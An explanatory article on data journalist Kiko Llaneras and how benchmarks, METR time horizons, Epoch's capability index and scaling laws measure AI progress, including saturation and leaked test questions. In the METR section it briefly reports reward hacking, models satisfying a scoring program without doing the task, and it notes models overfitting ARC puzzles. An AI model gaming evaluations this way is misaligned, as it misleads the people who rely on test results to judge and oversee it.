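# Kiko Llaneras on measuring the pace of AI progress with benchmarks and charts

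## Who Kiko Llaneras is and how he writes about AI

Kiko Llaneras is a Spanish data journalist who leads the data and graphics team at *El País*, a national newspaper based in Madrid. He writes for general readers about elections, football, pandemics and, since at least 2023, artificial intelligence, explaining them mostly through charts, probabilities and short calculations. In his articles on AI, he uses test scores and adoption figures to show how fast the technology is moving.

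### From bacteria to elections

Llaneras came to journalism from engineering. He earned a doctorate in industrial automation and electronics at the Polytechnic University of Valencia and lectured at the University of Girona, according to *Kiko Llaneras*, a biography by the Madrid think tank Real Instituto Elcano. He spent about ten years researching mathematical models of bacteria. Arias (2024), in *Kiko Llaneras, periodista de datos (El País)*, a long interview for the Revista de Innovación en Periodismo, adds that he helped to found Politikon, a political analysis site, and to launch the newspaper *El Español*. He has written for *El País* since 2016.

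His weekly newsletter mixes explanations, charts and predictions. In March 2024 it had 35,000 subscribers, a tenth of *El País*'s paying readers. By 2026 it had more than 42,000, according to *Kiko Llaneras*, a speaker biography from the business conference South Summit, and had won the Vicente Verdú Prize for innovative journalism.

Llaneras told Arias that he writes for the person he was two weeks earlier, before he had read up on the subject and talked to experts. He remembers what surprised him and passes it on. This gives his own voice less authority, which he thinks is right, since two weeks of study don't make anyone an expert. Much of his AI writing therefore depends on measures other people built, and his charts of test scores can be no better than the tests behind them.

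### *Piensa claro* and forecasts with numbers

In 2022 Llaneras published *Piensa claro*, a book of eight rules for making sense of a world full of data. It became a bestseller in Spain, and Penguin published an English translation, *Think Clearly*, in 2025. Penguin's page describes the book as practical tools and shortcuts for people facing conflicting data. Several of its ideas apply directly to trends and forecasts.

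One piece of Llaneras's advice is to get used to handling numbers. He explained in a later essay that he means sums on a napkin, and added that the mathematics people use from day to day is simple. Sums like these can show why growth rates matter so much in arguments about AI. Two people can agree that something is "growing exponentially" and still expect very different futures, because a quantity that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, while one that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold.

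He also insists that things happen for more than one reason. When Arias asked how the data team applies the book's rules, Llaneras said that it starts with scepticism towards easy answers and obvious explanations, looks for data, and uses the scientific method as its manual. A rising line on an AI chart calls for the same scepticism, because the newer model may have had more training or better data, or may simply have been trained on similar questions.

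Selection can also mislead. According to the bookseller Bookbot, one of the book's puzzles is why so many footballers are born in January. The usual explanation is that youth teams group children by calendar year, so those born in January are the oldest and biggest in their group and coaches pick them more often. People who chart AI progress also select, but deliberately. Many plot only the best model at each date, so their charts track the frontier and give little information about the typical product.

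Because journalists work in a hurry, Llaneras assumes his team's answers are partial and provisional. He tells readers what the team has and has not looked into, and uses words such as "could" and "perhaps" where they apply. In his experience, readers tolerate uncertainty well.

He takes the same attitude to his predictions. He has worked on election forecasts since 2012, and in that time he has moved from reporting polls to estimating probabilities. For example, he gives the chance that a party reaches a majority instead of predicting an exact number of seats. He has also put numbers on subjective judgements. At the start of a year he assigns probabilities to events, and at the end he reviews the list and admits his misses. He complains that ordinary pundits can lean one way one week and the other way the next, then claim to have been right.

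A 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, since that should occur three times in ten. Forecasters therefore score many predictions together. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. In the interview, Llaneras praises online forecasting platforms that keep each user's record and account for both accuracy and the risk the user accepted, though he doesn't refer to a particular formula. He compares them to a Wikipedia for forecasts. He thinks they proved useful during the war in Ukraine, more because they pool what many people know and update fast than because their users know more than journalists.

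Anyone who extends a trend line on an AI chart is making a forecast. Llaneras's own practice is a fair standard for such forecasts, which should name a quantity, a date and a probability so that people can check them later.

### His early view of language models

The AI systems in question are mostly language models, programs that calculate how likely each possible next word or word fragment is to follow a given text. Developers train a model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. To write, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A second round of training rewards answers that people prefer or that turn out to be correct, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

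Llaneras (2023) set out his first impressions in *Por una mirada híbrida*, published in the February 2023 issue of the magazine *Letras Libres*, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. He wrote that a new generation of language models had suddenly multiplied the abilities of AI. The models understood instructions far better than the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, he wrote, and could then answer a question, summarise a text, correct code or produce an image. He called the leap evident and thought expectations were probably inflated, but he took it for granted that the technology would have consequences.

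These judgements are compatible, but he supported them unevenly. For the leap, he offered the comparison with voice assistants, which any reader could try at home, but no test score or chart. To show how high expectations were, he cited a survey in which hundreds of experts gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI with human-like intelligence. Half of them named a year before 2061, and 90% named a year within the next century. Llaneras concluded that people alive now might see it. But an expert who answered 2060 thought there was an equal chance that it would arrive later or never. Llaneras seems to have read the result mainly as a sign of the mood. He did not say which expectations were too high, or by how much.

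Llaneras was most interested in AI's cultural consequences, and he expected it to wear down the border between the sciences and the humanities. He argued that because the models handle text and learn by reinforcement, which he described as learning somewhat haphazardly, they are more organic, imperfect and biased than cold calculating machines or sets of rigid "if A, then B" rules. He also wondered whether they were creative. The image generators of the day could not count and drew hands with six fingers, but he thought they chose colours and textures with better taste than he did. He reasoned that such machines would unsettle the humanities at least as much as the sciences, and would reward people who are comfortable in both. His description of training covers only the second of its two rounds, and most of what a language model learns comes from the first, in which it predicts text. But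 he was right that the models aren't sets of rigid rules, because nobody writes their behaviour down as rules in either round.

Llaneras followed this with seven reasons for what he called a hybrid view of the world. One, which he credited to the computational linguist Carmen Torrijos, was that tasks that required programming might stop requiring it. He imagined telling a spreadsheet aloud to convert a column to euros or work out a weekly average. He was more guarded about creative work, and called it rash to predict the uses of a new technology. Another reason was that measurement cannot settle everything. No calculation can weigh the happiness of bathing in the sea against the risk of drowning, and hospitals and town councils strike such balances every day. He was equally critical of people who ignore evidence, and argued that empathy and intuition would never have established that newborn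 babies sleep more safely on their backs.

By the March 2024 interview, he had turned to the uses of AI. He told Arias that people should not let the dangers of AI distract them from its potential new uses and benefits, mainly because good applications are hard to imagine in advance and somebody has to look for them. He began with analysis on a scale that people cannot manage by hand. A newsroom could run Google Street View photographs through an AI system, count the men and women visible in different streets at different hours, and find places that women avoid, perhaps because they are unsafe. Reporters could map a city's trees in the same way, or search years of parliamentary speeches for patterns.

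He also argued that generative AI makes it easier to experiment, because it can turn large amounts of loose text into structured data, and that it can adapt a story to a reader's age and where they live. He was emphatic that everyone who programs was already using AI. He expected programmers to become more like editors of code than writers, though they would still need to read it well enough to judge whether it worked and was safe. But he thought image generators were not yet precise enough for detailed infographics, and that newsrooms still needed people to supervise the routine conversion and translation of graphics.

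The examples come from journalism, and the Street View project was hypothetical. They make it plausible that a debate confined to risks would miss something valuable. They are not evidence of how large the risks are, and Llaneras did not claim they were. That same year he drew a map of opinions about AI and placed himself among those who expected it to be very powerful, in a moderately optimistic spot, as he recalled in *Is there a 10% chance that AI will kill us all?* (Llaneras, 2026).

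In the interview he also remarked in passing that advances were coming at an accelerated pace. Like the "evident" leap of the year before, this was an impression, and a reader who disagreed had nothing to check it against.

### Benchmarks, saturation and training compute

The usual remedy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. An easy question might ask whether the pressure of a gas in a sealed, rigid container halves, stays the same, doubles or quadruples when the gas warms from 300 to 600 kelvin. A model earns one point for choosing "doubles", the correct answer, and nothing for any other choice. Its score is the percentage of questions it gets right. With four options, blind guessing yields about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. Other benchmarks ask for a number or a working program,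 and a computer checks the result.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish between them. Suppose an exam has 200 questions and two models get 188 and 191 right, or 94% and 95.5%. At that level, chance in the choice of questions moves a score by about one and a half percentage points in either direction, so the ranking means very little. Saturation also distorts the picture over time. Once a model scores 95%, its successors can gain at most five more points, however much more capable they are, so the line on the chart flattens even if AI progress hasn't slowed.

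Training compute describes what goes into a model. It is the total number of calculations used to train it. For language models a rule of thumb gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text

The six is the number of operations each parameter requires for each fragment, about two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a six followed by 24 zeros. This quantity has no ceiling, so it never saturates. But it measures the effort that goes into training, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. It also leaves out the computing a finished model does to answer questions.

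By August 2026 Llaneras was presenting readers with measurements such as benchmark results and user numbers, in *Charts that explain the rise of artificial intelligence*, an article written with two colleagues (Llaneras, Montalvo and Casse, 2026). Most of the argument about pace relies on three kinds of chart. Exam-score charts plot the percentage of correct answers against the date of each model. Trend lines follow a quantity with no fixed maximum, such as training compute or the length of the tasks a model can complete, usually on a scale where steady doubling appears as a straight line. Adoption curves show how the share of a population using a technology changes in the years after its launch.

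## Exam scores and tests that stop being useful

The first chart in the August 2026 article plots benchmark results over time. Llaneras and colleagues explain it with three scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, got 36%. People with doctorates get about 65% in their own fields. The best models now approach 95%, so the test can measure little further progress. The journalists add that coding and mathematics benchmarks show the same pattern.

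### Where the 65% comes from

David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. "Google-proof" means that the test was meant to defeat a clever outsider even with a search engine. Specialists wrote the questions, each with four options. Other specialists in the same field then answered them, and so did skilled people from other fields who could search the web freely. The outsiders spent more than half an hour on average and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), only nine points better than guessing. The specialists, some of them still doctoral students, got 65%. Their score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect, as *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) notes.

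GPQA comes in three nested sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions. The smallest, Diamond, keeps only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Llaneras and colleagues don't say which set they mean, but the 95% they report fits Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard with 95.45% at the start of September, and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

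Sources disagree about which set of questions the 65% human score comes from. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports it for the 448-question set, while *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, and Artificial Analysis both report it for Diamond. Diamond is very unlikely, because if both validators had to answer a question correctly for it to be included, their score on the Diamond questions must be 100%. So the article probably compares people's score on a broad set of questions with models' scores on a filtered one.

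A fair comparison needs experts who had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer Diamond for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. On this evidence, the human line belongs about five points higher, and the best models lead by roughly 25 points instead of 30. The mismatch is a small flaw in the comparison and doesn't change when models overtook the experts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, scored 50.6%, and o1-preview, released on the day of the announcement, scored 73.3%, above both human figures.

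Scoring rules can also differ from one point on a chart to the next. Models often give different answers to the same question, so *Prompting Science Report 1* asked each Diamond question 100 times. A tester can require all 100 answers to be correct, require at least 90, or count only the most common answer. OpenAI reports that o1-preview scores 73.3% on a single attempt and 78.3% when only the most common of 64 answers counts. A chart that mixed these two rules could show a five-point gain without any change in the model.

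This doesn't seem to happen much. The research group Epoch AI compared published Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own reruns and found no significant differences. For example, OpenAI reported a score of 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%.

### How a ceiling bends the curve

Guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option test. Suppose a model knows the answer to some share of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its score is then that share plus a quarter of the remainder, and a little algebra recovers the share:

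share known = (score − 25) / 75

| | Score | Corrected for guessing | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 36% | 15% | 64% |
| Experts in their own field | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| Best models, 2026 | 95% | 93% | 5% |

The correction changes the earliest scores most. GPT-4 had more than half the experts' score on the raw scale but little more than a quarter of it on the corrected one. That put it close to the outsiders with a search engine, whose score falls from 34% to 12%. The rise since then also looks steeper, about sixfold instead of less than threefold. The formula is crude because knowledge is seldom all or nothing. Someone who can rule out two options will guess right half the time, and a tempting wrong option can lower a guesser's score below 25%.

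Error rates are more informative than scores at the top of the scale. Going from 64% wrong to 5% wrong cuts errors about thirteenfold, which is between three and four halvings. The first halving, from 64% to 32%, raises the line on the chart by 32 points, the next by 16 and the one after by 8. The curve would therefore flatten even if errors halved at regular intervals. Going from 90% to 95% right adds only 5 points but halves the errors, so someone checking a thousand answers has 50 mistakes to find instead of 100.

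Error rates have their own weakness, because exams contain errors too. If 3% of the questions had a wrong answer in the key, a perfect model would score 97%, and a model that went from 90% to 95% would have cut its mistakes on the sound questions from seven points to two. Nobody can tell from the score alone how many of the errors come from the key. The differences also involve very few questions. On a 198-question exam, 5% wrong is about ten questions, and the three-quarters of a point that separated Vals AI's first three models is about a question and a half.

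In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. Llaneras and colleagues were right to present it as a measure nearing the end of its usefulness. The 95% score they cite is good evidence that models have improved enormously since 2023, but it is almost useless for judging whether they improved faster or slower in 2026 than in 2025.

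### Harder tests, and models that learn them

Llaneras writes that researchers keep devising new tests because existing ones become saturated. His example is ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. He adds that AI systems eventually learn to solve such tests too.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models made little progress for five years. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, described a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI had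 trained the tested version on the public practice puzzles, and it later confirmed that the o3 it released to customers was a different version. A chart that labels either score simply "o3" therefore shows the result of a version the public could not use.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules. By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). The company Poetiq got 54% at about $30 a puzzle by wrapping Gemini 3 Pro in a program that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. Six months later Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%.

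The first version, ARC-AGI-1, is now a clear example of saturation. In ARC Prize's table of results from June to November 2026, ten entries from three companies tie at 98.5%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%, so they can still be ranked.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to discover by experiment what counts as winning. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the leading AI systems. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month. On 2 September, GPT-6 appeared in the table with 99.95%.

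That last figure depends on the harness, the software that passes the model each screen of a game and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. An alternative, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. OpenAI had already complained about the loss of reasoning between moves in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it traced GPT-5.6's low score to this loss.

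The right number for a chart depends on the comparison. The standard harness suits a ranking of models because it treats all companies alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. With its full memory, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

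By December the gap between the two set-ups was still wide. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. In the foundation's annual contest, where programs must run offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, which will test the ability to invent new ideas.

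This history supports what Llaneras and colleagues wrote. When they published on 29 August, the highest ARC-AGI-3 score in ARC Prize's table was 30.16%, from late July. Four days later the test was nearly solved, at least with the adapter. Still, "eventually" is a weak forecast by the standard Llaneras sets for his own predictions, because it has no date, so no failure could refute it.

The tests also seem to stop being useful sooner. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. Faster progress would explain this, but so would more attention from AI companies. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all reporting ARC-AGI scores with their new models, which gave each a reason to work on such puzzles.

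### Leaked questions and memorised answers

A high exam score means much less if the student has already seen the questions. Benchmark questions circulate on the web and can end up in a model's training text. ARC Prize scores models on private puzzles for this reason. Even so, while checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed that the model's reasoning named the correct colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model had evidently absorbed a good deal of ARC material. ARC Prize concluded that models were overfitting both of the first two versions, meaning that they had trained on public puzzles so similar to the private ones that their scores overstated their ability. It could not tell whether the companies had intended this, or how much it helped.

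For GPQA, the natural check is to change the questions and see whether scores fall. *VeRA* (2026) did this by turning the 198 Diamond questions into 871 variants. Sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. If the models had just memorized the original answers, they should have scored clearly lower on the variants. The result is reassuring but not decisive, because language models rather than human experts checked the answers to the variants, and *VeRA* explicitly does not treat this comparison as a test of familiarity.

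Researchers at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, got a much more worrying result from a simpler change. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in each question with "none of the other answers", which became the correct choice. A student who understands the question can still reject the three wrong options, but recognising the right phrase no longer helps because it is gone. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, and by 50% on a private set of university entrance questions. The losses ranged from 10% to 93% depending on the model. They were larger on public questions than on private ones, and larger in the original language than in translation, as one would expect if the models had seen the originals in training.

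The comparison between public and private questions is the strongest part of that evidence. The overall drop is harder to interpret, because "none of the above" may be hard for models for reasons unrelated to memory. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found losses of 30 to 50% across 28 models when "none of the above" was the correct choice, and its subtitle refers to parallel patterns in people. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe) replaced a random option with "none of the above", and 18 models lost 12.1 points on average. On a four-option test, a random replacement removes the correct answer about one time in four. If the whole loss came from those questions, accuracy on them would have fallen by nearly 50 points, which is in line with the other two studies.

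Memorization therefore probably inflates some scores, especially those of weaker models, but it can't explain everything the strongest models do. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and no training text contained the solution. Charts of scores on public exam questions are most reliable for showing large changes. Leaked questions could easily account for a two-point lead, but a rise from 36% to 95% is far too large for them to explain if *VeRA*'s variants are a reasonably fair test.

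### Exams and open-ended work

Even a genuine 95% shows only that a model can answer short questions with known answers. OpenAI warned in 2024 that although o1 beat experts on GPQA Diamond, it was not necessarily more capable than a PhD in all respects. Research consists largely of choosing the question and noticing when a promising result is wrong.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an attempt to test this directly. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

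Two questions from one field are too few to measure the size of the gap, but they suggest that models can score far above experts on an exam like GPQA and still fall short of them in open-ended research. The article's paragraph on benchmarks is consistent with this, since its only claim is that models are making steady gains on tests. But a reader who sees the models' line cross the experts' line may well infer more than that.

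Epoch AI says new tests should drop at least one feature of the saturated exams, which used only text, took a person a few hours at most, were easy to grade, and set problems that human experts could solve better than machines. To test models on more than text, Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of flat-pack furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appeared. In May 2026 the top models scored about 40%. If a test doesn't need to be easy to grade, AI work can go to the judges who already assess people, such as journal editors or prize juries. Tests that go beyond what human experts can do would set problems that no person has solved, or optimisation tasks such as making a program run faster, where a model can keep improving after it passes the best human result.

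## Trend lines for task length, computing power and reasoning models

Exam scores cannot exceed 100%, so tracking AI over many years requires a measure that can keep growing. One candidate is the time a task takes a person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, uses it to calculate a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

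### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people doing the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which is less distorted by one slow attempt than an ordinary average is. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates.

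The models then attempt the same set of more than a hundred tasks. METR connects each model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and gives it six independent runs at every task. Most scoring is automatic, but staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the relation between task length and success. It has this form:

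chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50% whatever the value of b. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 67% for a one-hour task, 33% for a four-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task.

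An employer who needed 80% reliability could therefore give this imaginary model tasks of up to half an hour, and one who needed 99% could give it tasks of up to 73 seconds. METR publishes 80% horizons, which follow a very similar trend, but not 99% horizons, because those would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

Despite the name, a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also isn't the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes it that way. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed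 results on the rest.

### From one hour to a working month

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. In January 2026 it revised the measurements with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of a little over four months for models released since 2023. It added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, when it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

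A working month is about 167 hours, so a horizon of one hour has to double about 7.4 times (the base-2 logarithm of 167) to reach it. That takes 52 months at seven months per doubling and 30 months at four. The best models had a horizon of roughly an hour in early 2025, so the trend line reaches a working month in mid-2029 at the slower pace and in the second half of 2027 at the faster one.

If METR's horizons were ten times too long, the line would need another 3.3 doublings, which would delay the date by 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. Choosing the wrong doubling time shifts the date by 22 months. A modest error in the growth rate therefore shifts the date as much as a tenfold error in the horizons, and its effect grows the further ahead the forecast reaches.

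METR forecast in 2025 that within a decade AI agents would complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. When the chart came out, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, went further and wrote that extending the line appeared to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028. He called the chart perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for an early date. The arithmetic behind such a date is sound if the trend holds, but the chart covers software work, and a model that can do a month of programming may still be poor at other jobs.

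Llaneras writes about AI's future in conditional terms and gives no dates. In the August 2026 article, Llaneras and colleagues wrote that the limits of these machines "remain to be seen". In his September column, he compared AI to nuclear energy and wrote that it too would carry risks "if it continues to advance". Both remarks leave room for a slowdown, which is a sensible warning to anyone extending a trend line, but they don't help in choosing between 2027 and 2029. In the same column he argued that the exact probability of an AI catastrophe matters less than it seems, because it is enough to believe that the technology is powerful. That reasoning doesn't apply to growth rates, where the exact number matters a great deal.

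### Clean tasks, long tasks and the choice of curve

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or of colleagues' recent decisions. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone already familiar with the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore covers less than a day's work for an employee who knows the project. Models did worse on messier tasks in METR's original research, and in a later study their results dropped substantially when scoring covered the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks.

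Other fields seem to follow similar exponential trends but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold difference is 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months if each doubling takes four months, so two occupations on parallel lines could reach the same horizon more than two years apart. This makes the doubling time more useful than the horizon to readers outside software, provided the lines are parallel.

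METR has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models well. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, it needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model completes nearly every task in the collection, METR has little data for estimating that point. Timothy B. Lee (2026) raised the problem in *The most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon*, published in April, five weeks before METR posted its warning. Long tasks are expensive to add because METR has to pay several professionals for days of work to time each one. Although the time horizon has no maximum in principle, the task collection limits how long a horizon METR can measure in practice.

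How the curve is fitted can change the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that limits how closely a curve follows the data, and the correction changed its measurements. Later that month it published an analysis by Alexander Barry of how modelling choices affect time horizons.

METR fitted straight, exponential and hyperbolic lines to the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejects the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off, because the data show no slowdown. That is a good reason to leave a ceiling off the chart, but weak evidence that none exists. On a logistic curve, the growth rate shrinks in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose horizons were approaching a ceiling of 320 hours, with an initial doubling time of four months. At 16 hours, 5% of the ceiling,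 the doubling time would have lengthened only to about 4.2 months, a change too small to detect in a few scattered points. At 160 hours, just short of a working month, it would have lengthened to eight months.

### Why reasoning models bent the trend

Much of the faster growth dates from the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Companies train such models by reinforcement learning. They give the model many problems whose answers a computer can check, let it write several attempts at each, and adjust its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The model gets better at habits such as splitting a problem into steps, checking a result and abandoning a bad approach.

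The finished model also does more computing for each answer. Producing one fragment of text takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 4 × 10¹³ operations to write 200 fragments. If it first writes 10,000 fragments of reasoning, the total rises about fiftyfold. Gemini 3 Flash used 160 million fragments to complete Artificial Analysis' set of benchmarks with reasoning turned on, about 22 times the 7.4 million it used with reasoning turned off.

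Companies had therefore found a way to improve answers without training a larger model. A chart of training compute omits the growing amount of computing used to produce these answers. Alcolea (2026) reported in *La inferencia de IA ya gasta más que el entrenamiento*, an August article for the Spanish technology site Xataka, that spending on running AI models had overtaken spending on training them.

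The change is easiest to see on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Scales like this estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, based on which models pass which tests. When the best models saturate an easy test, harder tests still separate them, and results from models tested on both connect the old scores to the new. The units are arbitrary and are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

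The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Its published scores allow a quick check:

| | Start | End | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.2 | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 137.6 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning models | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.5 | 14.9 |

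A slope drawn from two points is crude, but both results are close to Epoch's. The ranking of individual models is much less certain. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point in that table, and the 90% range for each model is about six points wide.

### Testing for acceleration

A trend line that looks steeper at one end may only reflect a lucky run of releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The analysts fitted eight candidate curves to each, from the slowest, a single straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a definite date.

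They judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they hadn't seen. This is a much stricter test than how well a curve fits existing points, because a flexible curve can fit almost any data and still forecast badly. For time horizons, they fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024, used it to predict later ones, and recorded the errors. Then they added one model at a time and repeated the test until there were none left to add. They had decided beforehand to rely mainly on errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four different ways, since a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

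Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

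The result is good evidence that AI progress sped up in programming and mathematics. It is weaker evidence about other fields, because reinforcement learning works best where computers can check the answers, as they can in those two. The result also doesn't show what caused the speed-up, because companies increased reinforcement learning, computing per answer and written reasoning within the same few months.

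Forecasts depend on whether the speed changed once or is still changing. Two straight lines imply that the index will keep rising by about 14 points a year, while an accelerating curve implies larger gains each year. Several accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate. Epoch's scores up to June 2026 don't settle the matter. A rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would reach about 161 by that month. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and the difference is well within that score's margin of error.

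Headlines about the speed of AI progress rarely include a unit. Alcolea (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* that Anthropic's AI was advancing twice as fast as the year before. On Epoch's index, that would mean 28 points a year instead of 14. On METR's chart, it could mean a doubling time of four months instead of eight, so the horizon would grow eightfold in a year rather than almost threefold.

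### Computing power and diminishing returns

Training compute has risen along with these measures, and researchers have a fairly exact account of what more of it buys. During the first round of training, called pretraining, they track the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. A model that gave the correct fragment a 25% chance every time would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as models grow. A common form is:

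loss = floor + k / C^g

C is training compute, k and g are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and the floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent g is small. If it were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the loss by 11%, and halving that part would take about a million times the original compute.

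These diminishing returns are compatible with the straight lines on other charts, because companies have multiplied their computing power year after year, and a small drop in loss can be enough for a model to write a program that runs instead of one that doesn't. But if compute grows by the same factor every year and methods stay the same, loss should fall by a little less each year.

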